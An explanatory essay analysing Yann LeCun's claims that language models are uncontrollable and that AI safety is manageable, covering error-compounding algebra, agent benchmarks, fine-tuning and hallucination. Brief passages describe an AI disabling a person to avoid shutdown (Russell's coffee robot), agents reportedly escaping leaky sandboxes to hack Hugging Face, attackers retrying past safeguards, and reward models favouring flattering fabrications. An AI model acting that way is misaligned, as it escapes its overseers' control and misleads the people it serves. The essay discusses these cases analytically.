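# Yann LeCun's two claims: language models cannot be controlled, and AI safety is a manageable engineering problem

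## The two claims and their exact wording

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio have since become deeply concerned about the risks of AI, but Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun thinks many of those risks are overblown and the constant warnings are counterproductive.

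LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta for about twelve years and left in late 2025, according to Distill Intelligence's *AMI Labs roots intelligence concept in developmental psychology*. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which he co-founded, and a professor at New York University. AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" AI systems among its aims.

Yann LeCun has made two claims for years. The first is that further training cannot make large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, reliably factual or safe. The second is that AI risk in general is a manageable engineering problem and no threat to humanity. Both claims circulate mostly in paraphrase, and some paraphrases are much stronger than what he said.

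### Tokens, fine-tuning and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text in tokens, units the size of a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Such a model is called autoregressive because each token depends on the tokens before it.

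Suppose a user asks for the date of a treaty. A bare language model doesn't look the date up and then write it down. It produces the opening words of a sentence, then the first piece of the year, then the next piece. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a reply to LeCun's case against these models, stresses that no hidden state of mind carries over between steps. Whatever concept or plan the model has, it must compute afresh from the text so far. (So if the first piece of the year is wrong, the rest of the answer has a wrong year to build on.)

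After this training, a model continues text in whatever way its data make likely, which may be rude, false or irrelevant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, or train it further to change how it behaves. LeCun described two ways of doing this in a published conversation with James Manyika, a senior Google executive (*Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika 2026). Experts can write good answers for the model to learn from, or people can rate many of the model's own answers, and training then adjusts its parameters to favour the kind they liked. LeCun objects that there are infinitely many possible questions. Developers fine-tune for the common ones, but a model that had seemed brilliant may produce nonsense on the long tail of other prompts.

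An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, so that it can take a series of actions as well as answer questions. An agent's mistake may delete a file before anyone has a chance to catch it, as a reader might catch a mistake in a chatbot's answer. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agents' actions from affecting the outside world.

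### Both claims in one lecture

LeCun set out both claims in a lecture at Harvard's mathematics department on 28 March 2024. His slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), are a convenient source because they present both claims in his own words and as part of a single argument.

Early on, under a heading that dismisses autoregressive generative models altogether, LeCun wrote that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed", that they "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and that they "are not controllable". He then gave a short formula in which the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer, and concluded, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

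The bracket in that verdict matters because LeCun was condemning one way of building AI and proposing another. A few slides later, he recommended language models for first drafts, stylistic polishing and help with writing code. His list of what they do badly included factual consistency, planning, mathematics and using tools such as search engines, though the entry on tools is now outdated, given what agents can do with them. He also listed "behaving properly", arguing that language models mimic the behaviour in their training data.

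LeCun's claim that AI safety is manageable comes at the end and concerns a proposed alternative to language models, which he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would predict the results of possible actions and choose those that best satisfy its stated objectives. Some of these objectives, the guardrails, would be permanent and meant to ensure safety whatever the task. LeCun said they can make the systems "safe by construction". On the last slides, he said that robots would not take over, because intelligence does not bring with it a desire to dominate and people will design the machines' goals. His solution to the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want, was "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems".

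In these closing slides, LeCun wrote that there is "no question" machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain, so his confidence does not depend on AI staying weak. He also wrote that guardrails *can* make such systems safe, which is a claim about what is possible. A few slides earlier, he had listed unsolved problems, including how to stop a system from making bad plans where its predictions are poor.

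LeCun kept to both positions afterwards. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, partly transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he again asked for systems that are controllable and safe by design, and contrasted them with LLMs, where safety depends on fine-tuning. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of another appearance, says he called future systems safe by construction and likened the level of risk to that of air travel. At a New York University seminar on 10 September 2025, PPC Land reported, he repeated the slide on language models almost word for word. The slide now included the condition "assuming independence of errors" beside the formula, which narrows what the formula can prove, but the verdict below it was unchanged.

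### Did LeCun call safety easy?

*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post about a similar lecture at MIT, quotes LeCun as writing of AI safety, "I'm not saying it's going to be easy". There he compared the task to making jet airliners reliable, which took decades, and objected only to people who make it sound unsolvable. Critics still often describe him as someone who thinks AI safety is easy, and the same post implicitly counts him among "people who think aligning AGI will be easy" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI at or above the human level).

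He was blunter in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, where he called AI safety a "complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve". He said this was because nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system, so there is nothing to make safe. But he also said that designing the guardrails is "not as difficult an issue as people have made it to be", because it resembles writing laws for people. So he thinks critics exaggerate the difficulty, which is far from calling the problem easy.

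LeCun came closest to the word in 2019, in a public exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worries about AI with badly chosen goals, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Somebody might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no desire for power. LeCun answered that such behaviours are "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". He added that controlling machines would be "much, much easier" than controlling people, because engineers can alter a machine's objectives directly.

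In the same thread LeCun wrote that "designing good objectives is hard", and that humanity has struggled with it for millennia. This is compatible with his other remarks. He used "easily" only about disasters in which a machine harms people because its designers left out an obvious safeguard. "Easier" meant easier than governing human beings, which is itself hard.

LeCun made a similar argument in an older Facebook post, quoted by Muehlhauser, which he labelled as not entirely serious. He wrote that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes" at once, as if someone had built a car with a huge engine and no brakes. These statements suggest that he thinks building AI that works well and reliably is hard and will take a long time, but that avoiding the very worst outcome takes little more than ordinary competence. I suspect that critics who say he considers the problem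 "easy" have applied the second half of this view to all of it.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, gave a stronger interpretation of LeCun's position, that superintelligent machines will pose "zero risk to humanity because we have corporate law". A commenter objected that LeCun had not said this and that his view was closer to "this problem looks likely to be manageable in a variety of ways". Another reader replied that LeCun had said the worst that can happen is that nobody finds a way to make the machines safe, and then "we won't deploy them", which, taken literally, leaves no risk.

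But LeCun has not always put it so strongly. In the passage about airliners, he allowed that getting safety slightly wrong "may hurt some people", as cars and aircraft have, and denied only that it would wipe out humanity. He is close to absolute about extinction, and told Forlini in October 2026 that he was not worried "at all" about it. In the article itself, the "zero concerns" of her headline refer to a recent string of incidents in which AI agents had got out of hand. LeCun called those incidents "totally preventable".

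LeCun's position, fairly stated, is that AI safety is a manageable engineering problem and that mistakes along the way may do harm but will not threaten humanity as a whole. The word "easy" comes from his critics. So does "zero risk" if it means no harm of any kind, though it comes close to what he says about extinction.

### Three senses of "controllable"

The word "controllable" needs the same care, because people on all sides of this dispute use it for at least three different things.

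In the strictest sense, a controllable system is *guaranteed* never to misbehave. A chatbot that gives a false date for a treaty once in ten million answers fails this test. LeCun is using this standard when he writes that language models "cannot be made factual", since they state many facts correctly. He also applies it to his own design. He told TIME that a system with hard-wired objectives "cannot produce an output" that breaks its guardrails.

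A system may also be controllable in the sense of being *reliable enough* for a given use, so the same chatbot can pass for one job and fail for another. One false date in a thousand is tolerable when a chatbot drafts quiz questions for a teacher to check, but not when it files court papers that nobody reviews. LeCun recommends language models for first drafts, which presupposes that they are reliable enough for some purposes.

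Finally, a system may be *containable and correctable* if it sometimes misbehaves but people can confine the damage, stop the system and repair it. In the 2019 debate, LeCun gave the example of Facebook, which had once chosen what to show its users by maximizing clicks and changed the objective when the results proved bad. Russell replied that the example supported his own argument, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. For an agent, a sandbox can confine the damage. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, LeCun told Forlini that the sandboxes had been "leaky and horribly designed", a criticism of containment that would apply whatever the agents' error rate.

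A system can fail one of these tests and pass another. Proof that no fine-tuning can eliminate a chatbot's errors would not settle whether the chatbot is good enough for a travel agency, or whether its operators can switch it off. LeCun's reassurances also rely on more than one sense of safety. A system that is "safe by construction" is guaranteed to be safe, whereas trial and error in sandboxes is for people who expect to find and correct faults. The TIME interview suggests that he combines the two by having the construction force the machine to obey its guardrails, while people still have to work out which guardrails to write.

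The two claims appear to be in tension. LeCun says nobody can make language models controllable without a major redesign, but companies already use agents that run on them, and the systems he expects to be safe are still under development. If he is right about language models, it is not obvious why the spread of these agents should cause so little alarm.

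## The argument that errors compound with length

LeCun uses one line of algebra to argue that language models cannot be controlled. He was already presenting it in March 2023, at a debate at New York University. At Harvard, he illustrated it with a large tree of every sequence of tokens a model could produce, branching at each step, and a much smaller tree inside it containing the correct answers. Each new token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the smaller tree.

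The chance that the first token stays on the small tree is 1 − e. The chance that the first two both stay is (1 − e) × (1 − e), and for an answer of n tokens

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time. An answer of 1,000 tokens, perhaps two pages of English, is right about once in 23,000 attempts. The chance of a correct answer halves roughly every 69 tokens. When e is small, this half-life is about 0.693 divided by e.

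| Error rate per token | Half-life | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 tokens | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 tokens | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Halving e doubles the length a model can manage at any given level of reliability. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows this by solving the formula for length. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Improving from 99% to 99.9% per step looks negligible on a test made of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. The same algebra can therefore support optimism about progress. LeCun's conclusion still holds, though, because for any fixed e above zero there is a length at which the model nearly always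 fails.

### The assumptions behind the formula

The algebra is right, but it depends on assumptions that Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from one. LeCun also assumes, in his picture of a small tree, that right answers are few and narrow.

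LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate. If eₖ is the chance that token k leaves the small tree of correct answers when no earlier token has, then P(correct) is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), whether or not errors are independent. The accuracy of long answers therefore depends on how the rate changes with position. If it starts at 1% and falls in inverse proportion to position, so that it is 0.5% at the second token and 0.01% at the hundredth, an answer of 1,000 tokens is still right about 93% of the time. If the rate climbs, the model does worse than LeCun's formula predicts. Both are plausible in advance, since a longer text determines more of what must come next but also gives the model more to keep track of.

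Independence matters because errors may be concentrated in certain questions. Suppose a model never errs on half of all questions and errs on 1 token in 50 on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it gets half of all 1,000-token answers right. If errors were independent at that same average rate, it would get only 0.004% right. For a given average, concentrating errors in some questions always raises the share of long answers that are correct, so the average error rate per token isn't enough to determine how reliable a model's long answers are.

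Whether a model can recover from an error depends on what e means. LeCun defined e as the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If that means no continuation could correct the answer, recovery is impossible by definition, but e is no longer the rate at which a model makes slips. A model that writes "1684, or rather 1648" has made a slip but is still within the set of correct answers, provided the reader accepts a corrected answer. If e means any slip at all, it is easy to measure, but whether the model recovers is an open question. The argument sounds strongest when errors are both frequent and fatal, but slips are frequent and only some of them are fatal. LeCun's slides give no value for e in either sense.

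There is reason to expect a language model to recover poorly from its mistakes. During training, it predicts the next token of text that somebody else wrote. In use, it continues its own text, including any mistakes, and text with mistakes is less like the text it was trained on. Researchers call this exposure bias, and it could make the second error more likely than the first.

As for the narrowness of right answers, a treaty has one date but a great many sentences can state it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argued that only about 5–10% of tokens really depend on distant context, while grammar and nearby words more or less fix the rest. They proposed separate error rates for the two groups:

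P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where k is the number of decisive tokens. Take 1,000 tokens of which 90 are decisive, with a 1% error rate on those and none on the others. The answer is right about 40% of the time. But if decisive tokens remain 9% of the text, the decay is still exponential, only slower, and at 10,000 tokens the chance is down to about 0.01%. To escape, k has to grow more slowly than the text, and Arbuzov and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis. They describe their framework as a synthesis of other people's findings and haven't fitted it to a single benchmark.

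A sequel, *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), re-examined the results most often cited for steep decay. It found that accuracy in them falls with features of the task, such as the number of facts to combine, and not with the number of tokens as such. The paper also partly supports LeCun, arguing that new kinds of failure keep appearing across an unlimited range of tasks, so no finite set of fixes can cover them all. This is close to his objection that fine-tuning cannot reach the long tail of prompts. But the paper argues that in a narrow deployment, such as reviewing one kind of contract, the same few failures recur and developers can deal with most of them.

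### Recovery, checking and retrying

A simple model shows how recovery can stop errors from compounding. Suppose a text is either on track or off track. At each step, a text that is on track goes off with probability 1%, and one that is off track gets back with probability 20%. In the long run, moves off track and back on must be equally frequent. If x is the share of time on track, then 0.01x = 0.20(1 − x), so x = 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. For a text that starts on track, the probability of being on track falls to about this level within about twenty steps and then stays there, however long the text gets.

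LeCun's formula is the special case in which the recovery rate is zero. With a recovery rate of even 1% per step, the text is on track half the time, however long it runs. Miranda proposes fitting a model of this kind to real systems and testing whether it describes them better than (1 − e)^n, but has not yet published results.

However, the 95% is only the chance that the text is on track at a given step. Over 1,000 steps, the text still goes astray nine or ten times, for an average of five steps each time. These errors do no harm in an essay if the writer corrects them before handing it in, but an agent may already have acted on them.

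Retrying can work even when a model never recovers from an error within an attempt. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so at least one succeeds about 99.5% of the time. In general, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − A)^K, where A is the success rate of each attempt.

This arithmetic assumes that the model has a reasonable chance of solving every problem. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on prompts that each combined two unrelated mathematics problems, and counted a success if any single attempt got both right. The average success rate was 8.2% with one attempt and only 33.3% with the largest number of attempts, which was 128 for seven of the models and 32 for the other. If every prompt had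 had an 8.2% chance, even 32 attempts would have raised the rate above 90%. Evidently the models could solve some pairs fairly often and others almost never. When errors clump in this way, a long flawless answer is more likely, but retrying hardly helps on some problems.

Someone or something must also recognise the successful attempt. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, does this almost perfectly, which is one reason AI has made such fast progress in mathematics (a later section describes this progress). Most checkers are worse. Suppose the success rate is still 10%, and a checker passes every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it passes 100 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so an answer that passes is right 92% of the time, and making more attempts doesn't change that figure.

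Liu and colleagues proved a general version for tasks with many steps, where the system checks each step, keeps what passes and retries what fails. Allowing more retries makes the system less likely to get stuck, but it doesn't make the accepted steps more accurate. In a hypothetical case with 100 steps, half of all candidates fail the check and at most 1 accepted step in 5,000 is wrong. With up to 12 tries per step, the whole task succeeds more than 95.6% of the time and takes fewer than 200 tries on average. If 1 accepted step in 100 were wrong, LeCun's formula would apply with the error rate of accepted steps in place of the model's own, and the chance of getting all 100 right would be at most 0.99^100, or 37%.

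So checking doesn't abolish the compounding of errors. It replaces the model's error rate with a different one, which may be a thousand times smaller or hardly smaller at all. The saving is still enormous when the checker is good. At a 1% error rate per token, a system that restarted a 1,000-token answer from the beginning after each failure would need about 23,000 attempts on average, whereas one that could check and retry each token would need barely more than 1,000 tokens in all. (LeCun might answer that a model with a checker attached is already the "major redesign" he was asking for. That is partly a question of what counts as a language model, and comes up later.)

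### Tests on long, simple tasks

LeCun's slide cites *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a classic programming exercise. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to near zero as the problems grew. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication examples, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when the training also included the steps of each calculation. The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that errors accumulate exponentially in tasks of this type.

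This was good evidence about the models of 2023 but weaker evidence for (1 − e)^n, because a model that has memorised small products without learning how to multiply will also fail on large ones, even without a build-up of random errors.

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that separates these explanations. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. But within 15 turns, the best model in this part of the study, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns than smaller ones.

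Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the error rate was not constant. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse a model did at turn 100. Even very large models, which performed well after a long correct history, deteriorated after a faulty one. Models thus tended to make more mistakes after earlier ones, much as the exposure-bias argument predicts.

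The experiment favours LeCun indirectly, by weakening the reply that models will recover from errors. Under his strict formula, the first error already ruins the answer, so a second makes it no worse. But if an error lowers the recovery rate in the two-state model from 20% to 1%, the share of time spent on track falls from 95% to 50%.

But the effect disappeared in "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer and are trained with rewards for correct results. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training shifts a model from producing likely continuations toward succeeding at the task, or that the model works out each turn without referring to its earlier answers. Telling ordinary models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

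Thinking also lengthened the task a model could do in one go. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers. With it, and with at least 80% accuracy counted as success, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These are 2025 models on an artificial task, so the exact figures matter less than the spread. Models with the same basic design, all producing one token at a time, differed by a factor of hundreds. It is hard to see how the design alone could set the error rate e so high that they must fail at long tasks.

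Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give LeCun more support in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They tested five leading models, including GPT-5, on replacing letters by a fixed rule, adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, all without calculators or other tools. Accuracy stayed near perfect for short problems and then collapsed, at lengths between 7 and 344 depending on the model and the task. The models answered ten problems in each reply, so they were producing more text than those lengths suggest. On all 19 combinations of model and task, the collapse was sharper than exponential and the data ruled out independent errors. Assuming a constant e therefore underestimates accuracy on short problems and overestimates it on problems past the point of collapse.

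Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found a similar plateau and fall, and offered a mechanism. At each step a language model weighs up which earlier tokens matter, a process known as attention. They propose that it does so slightly inaccurately, and that the inaccuracies add up harmlessly until they cross a threshold and a wrong token comes out. Their formula has two parameters: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When q is 2 it simplifies to

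accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. With r at 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give about 80%, 40% and 16% at the other three lengths, so it is too pessimistic at first and too optimistic later.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, with some systematic deviations and one complete failure, while (1 − r)^n fitted badly. It also fitted a task in which the model had to apply one simple operation after another, a kind of composition that some people had taken Dziri's results to show language models couldn't do. Both papers count against LeCun's formula, but both also describe a length beyond which a model working unaided goes from dependable to useless, which he could fairly cite.

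### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) challenges the formula directly. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model that got about one move in a thousand wrong. By LeCun's formula, its chance of a flawless run is less than 1 in 10^450.

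The system ran the model afresh for every move and showed it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so that old mistakes and irrelevant text couldn't pile up. It then sampled several answers for each move and stopped when one was three votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is one rival wrong answer, the vote goes the right way with probability

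1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where k is the required lead. At p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, and a million moves then succeed 99.9% of the time. A lead of two votes would have given only about 35%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks don't become exponentially expensive.

The run produced no errors. It refutes the idea that language models' per-step error rates must rule out tasks of that length. The algebra still holds, since the chance of success is still a product of a million factors.

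It is less clear how far the result carries over to other work. The researchers supplied the strategy, the puzzle breaks naturally into identical small moves, and each move has exactly one right answer that the votes can agree on. Voting also fails if the model keeps making the same mistake, which nearly happened here. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if the errors were independent. The researchers reduced the number of these moves by discarding overlong and badly formatted answers, which tended to come from confused reasoning. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

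Sinha and colleagues had found majority voting of little use on their own task. The results probably differ because Sinha and colleagues voted only on the result of a long chain of steps, when few of the samples may agree on the right answer. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the cost of running their method grows exponentially with the number of steps between votes. Its success therefore depends heavily on breaking up the task, and somebody has to know how to do that.

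### Do agents have a half-life?

Most real work is messier than a puzzle, and some mistakes in it are easy to undo. The best-known data on AI agents come from METR, a research organisation that measures how long the tasks agents can complete take people. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that success falls as tasks get longer, and that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time. The researchers also read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. They reported that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

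Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that the curves fitted a simple rule in which an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute that a person would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that manages one day's work half the time will manage two days' work a quarter of the time. The rule also implies that the task length for 80% success should be about a third of the length for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which was close enough given the noise. Ord inferred that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Nobody has found a closer match to LeCun's formula in realistic tasks, though Ord's rule measures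 length in minutes of human work rather than tokens.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. A new analysis had fitted curves with an extra parameter for how the failure rate changes during a task, where 1 means it stays constant and lower values mean it falls. The value was around 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people. An agent that got through the start of a task therefore seemed fairly unlikely to fail later, which is the opposite of errors compounding.

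That reading has trouble too. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this kind cannot show whether the failure rate declines within a task, because some tasks are simply harder than others of the same length. Long tasks defeat an agent quickly if they are hard, and the successes that remain come mostly from easy ones. The curve flattens even if the rate within every single task is constant or rising. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

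Zhao got around the problem by looking at agents that had attempted the same task more than once. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If two successes at the shorter task are more likely than one at the longer task, the failure rate rises as a task goes on. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no evidence of a declining failure rate for any model. The results pointed to a rising rate for each of the five most capable models in the older of two data sets.

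The newer data were less clear. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually been timed doing, none of the ten most capable models showed a definite rise. The analysis also assumes that a two-hour task is as hard per minute as a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the same pattern would appear even if errors did not build up. To settle this, researchers would have to test agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

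*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a failure rate that accelerates, with collapse in as few as sixteen steps when agents direct themselves. Its figures are difficult to use as a test of LeCun's formula. The paper gives a mean reliability of 61% per step. If that were constant, about 2% would remain after eight steps, but the paper projects 42% after eight steps and 24% after a hundred.

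Nobody yet knows whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task. The agent data support LeCun's broader observation that longer tasks fail more often, but not his further claim that this is unfixable, since the length of task that agents can manage has kept growing without the redesign he called for.

### Correct answers and safe behaviour

LeCun put "not controllable" on the same slide as the formula, as though it followed from the formula. But the formula concerns the set of *correct* answers, and most answers outside that set are harmless. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a treaty has left that set without hurting anyone or defying instructions.

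The same algebra would apply to a second tree, of safe answers, with h as the probability that a step leaves it. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm with each action, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such event in a million actions is about 63%. This is a decent argument that a widely used system with any such error rate can't be controllable in the guaranteed sense. It would apply to a system of any design, including LeCun's, if h were above zero. The argument also requires a value for h, which measuring e doesn't provide, because a model may often be wrong but rarely dangerous, or the reverse.

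The remedies don't fully carry over to safety either. Retries help with a mathematics problem because one success is enough and failed attempts do no harm, whereas a single safety failure may cause serious damage. An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards on 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts 99.5% of the time. A checker helps most if it examines an action before the agent carries it out.

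The formula also gives no reason to expect a model to resist correction. A system whose errors compound is bad at long plans of every kind, including plans to deceive its operators or avoid being switched off, so LeCun's arithmetic would be mildly reassuring on this point if it held in full. A system with a very small e and a harmful goal would be more troubling, because it could follow a harmful plan for thousands of steps without making a mistake.

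## What fine-tuning can and cannot guarantee

LeCun's second argument for calling language models uncontrollable is that fine-tuning cannot reach the long tail of unusual prompts. This would hold even if every answer were one word long. He gave the fullest version in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said fine-tuning might cover "80% or whatever" of the questions people ask, but the prompts used in training are a tiny part of all possible prompts, and the system ends up as a giant lookup table. He also told Manyika that having experts write answers for an ever wider range of questions gets "ridiculously expensive" (LeCun and Manyika).

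Fine-tuning can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the examples in any training set. Unusual prompts can also cause a disproportionate share of failures. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 1,000 familiar requests, which make up 80% of the total, and on 1 in 20 unusual ones. It fails on 1.08% of all requests, and making it perfect on the familiar ones would only reduce that to 1%.

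LeCun's argument is weakest where it treats fine-tuning as a lookup table. If a model learned from a trained prompt only how to answer that prompt and close variants, he would be right that developers cannot control its answers to other prompts. But if training carries over to prompts nobody tried, developers have some control over those answers too, though perhaps not the kind they wanted.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

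At each step, a language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A higher score means a higher probability. Since exp(z) is always above zero, every token keeps some chance, however small.

To fine-tune a model on an expert's answer, the training software runs the model on the answer and records the probability it assigned to each token. The software adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so the total is large when the model assigned the answer a low probability. It then calculates how a slight change in each of the model's billions of parameters would affect the total, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many thousands of examples, answers like the expert's are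 much more probable.

No finite difference in scores guarantees that a model will produce a token that begins a refusal rather than one that begins a dangerous answer. If the refusal token scores 5 higher, it is about 148 times as likely, and if it scores 14 higher, it is about 1.2 million times as likely.

With human ratings, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge the language model's answers, because people can't rate millions of them. The developers then adjust the language model to earn higher predicted ratings, with a penalty for straying too far from what it was before. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is

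new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β),

where r is the predicted rating and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take a prompt with one bad answer, at 10%, and one good one, at 90%. If the good answer is rated 5 points higher and β is 1, the bad answer falls to about 1 in 1,300. That is a big improvement, but the formula only reweights the answers. It never removes one.

For a prompt nobody rated, the reward r is the reward model's estimate. The ratings themselves are also flawed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication may get a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026).

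An ordinary computer program can have a rule that runs every time, such as "never send an email without asking". Developers can put rules like this around a language model, in the software that carries out its instructions, but fine-tuning doesn't put one inside. (They can also have the software always pick the most probable token. This removes chance from the answer to any given prompt, but still leaves nobody knowing which prompts lead to bad answers.)

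### Why models invent facts

LeCun's claim is easiest to test on factual accuracy, because he wrote on his slide that language models "cannot be made factual" and because researchers have both a theory and measurements. They use the term "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood produced by a language model.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The paper, mostly by researchers at OpenAI, explains such errors in two stages.

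The first concerns the base model, which is the model before any fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the simpler job of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ.

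Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the term containing |V| and |E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies, and the usual training keeps it small. A base model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore write false ones.

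Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts there are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings so far were of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears often, so models seldom get it wrong. This supports LeCun's picture of a long tail and gives an estimate of its size.

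But the theory also undercuts his diagnosis. The proof applies to any system fitted to the distribution of language, whether or not it produces one token at a time, so a redesign that kept the same training goal would still have the problem. Kalai and colleagues remark that, statistically, the token-by-token view matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

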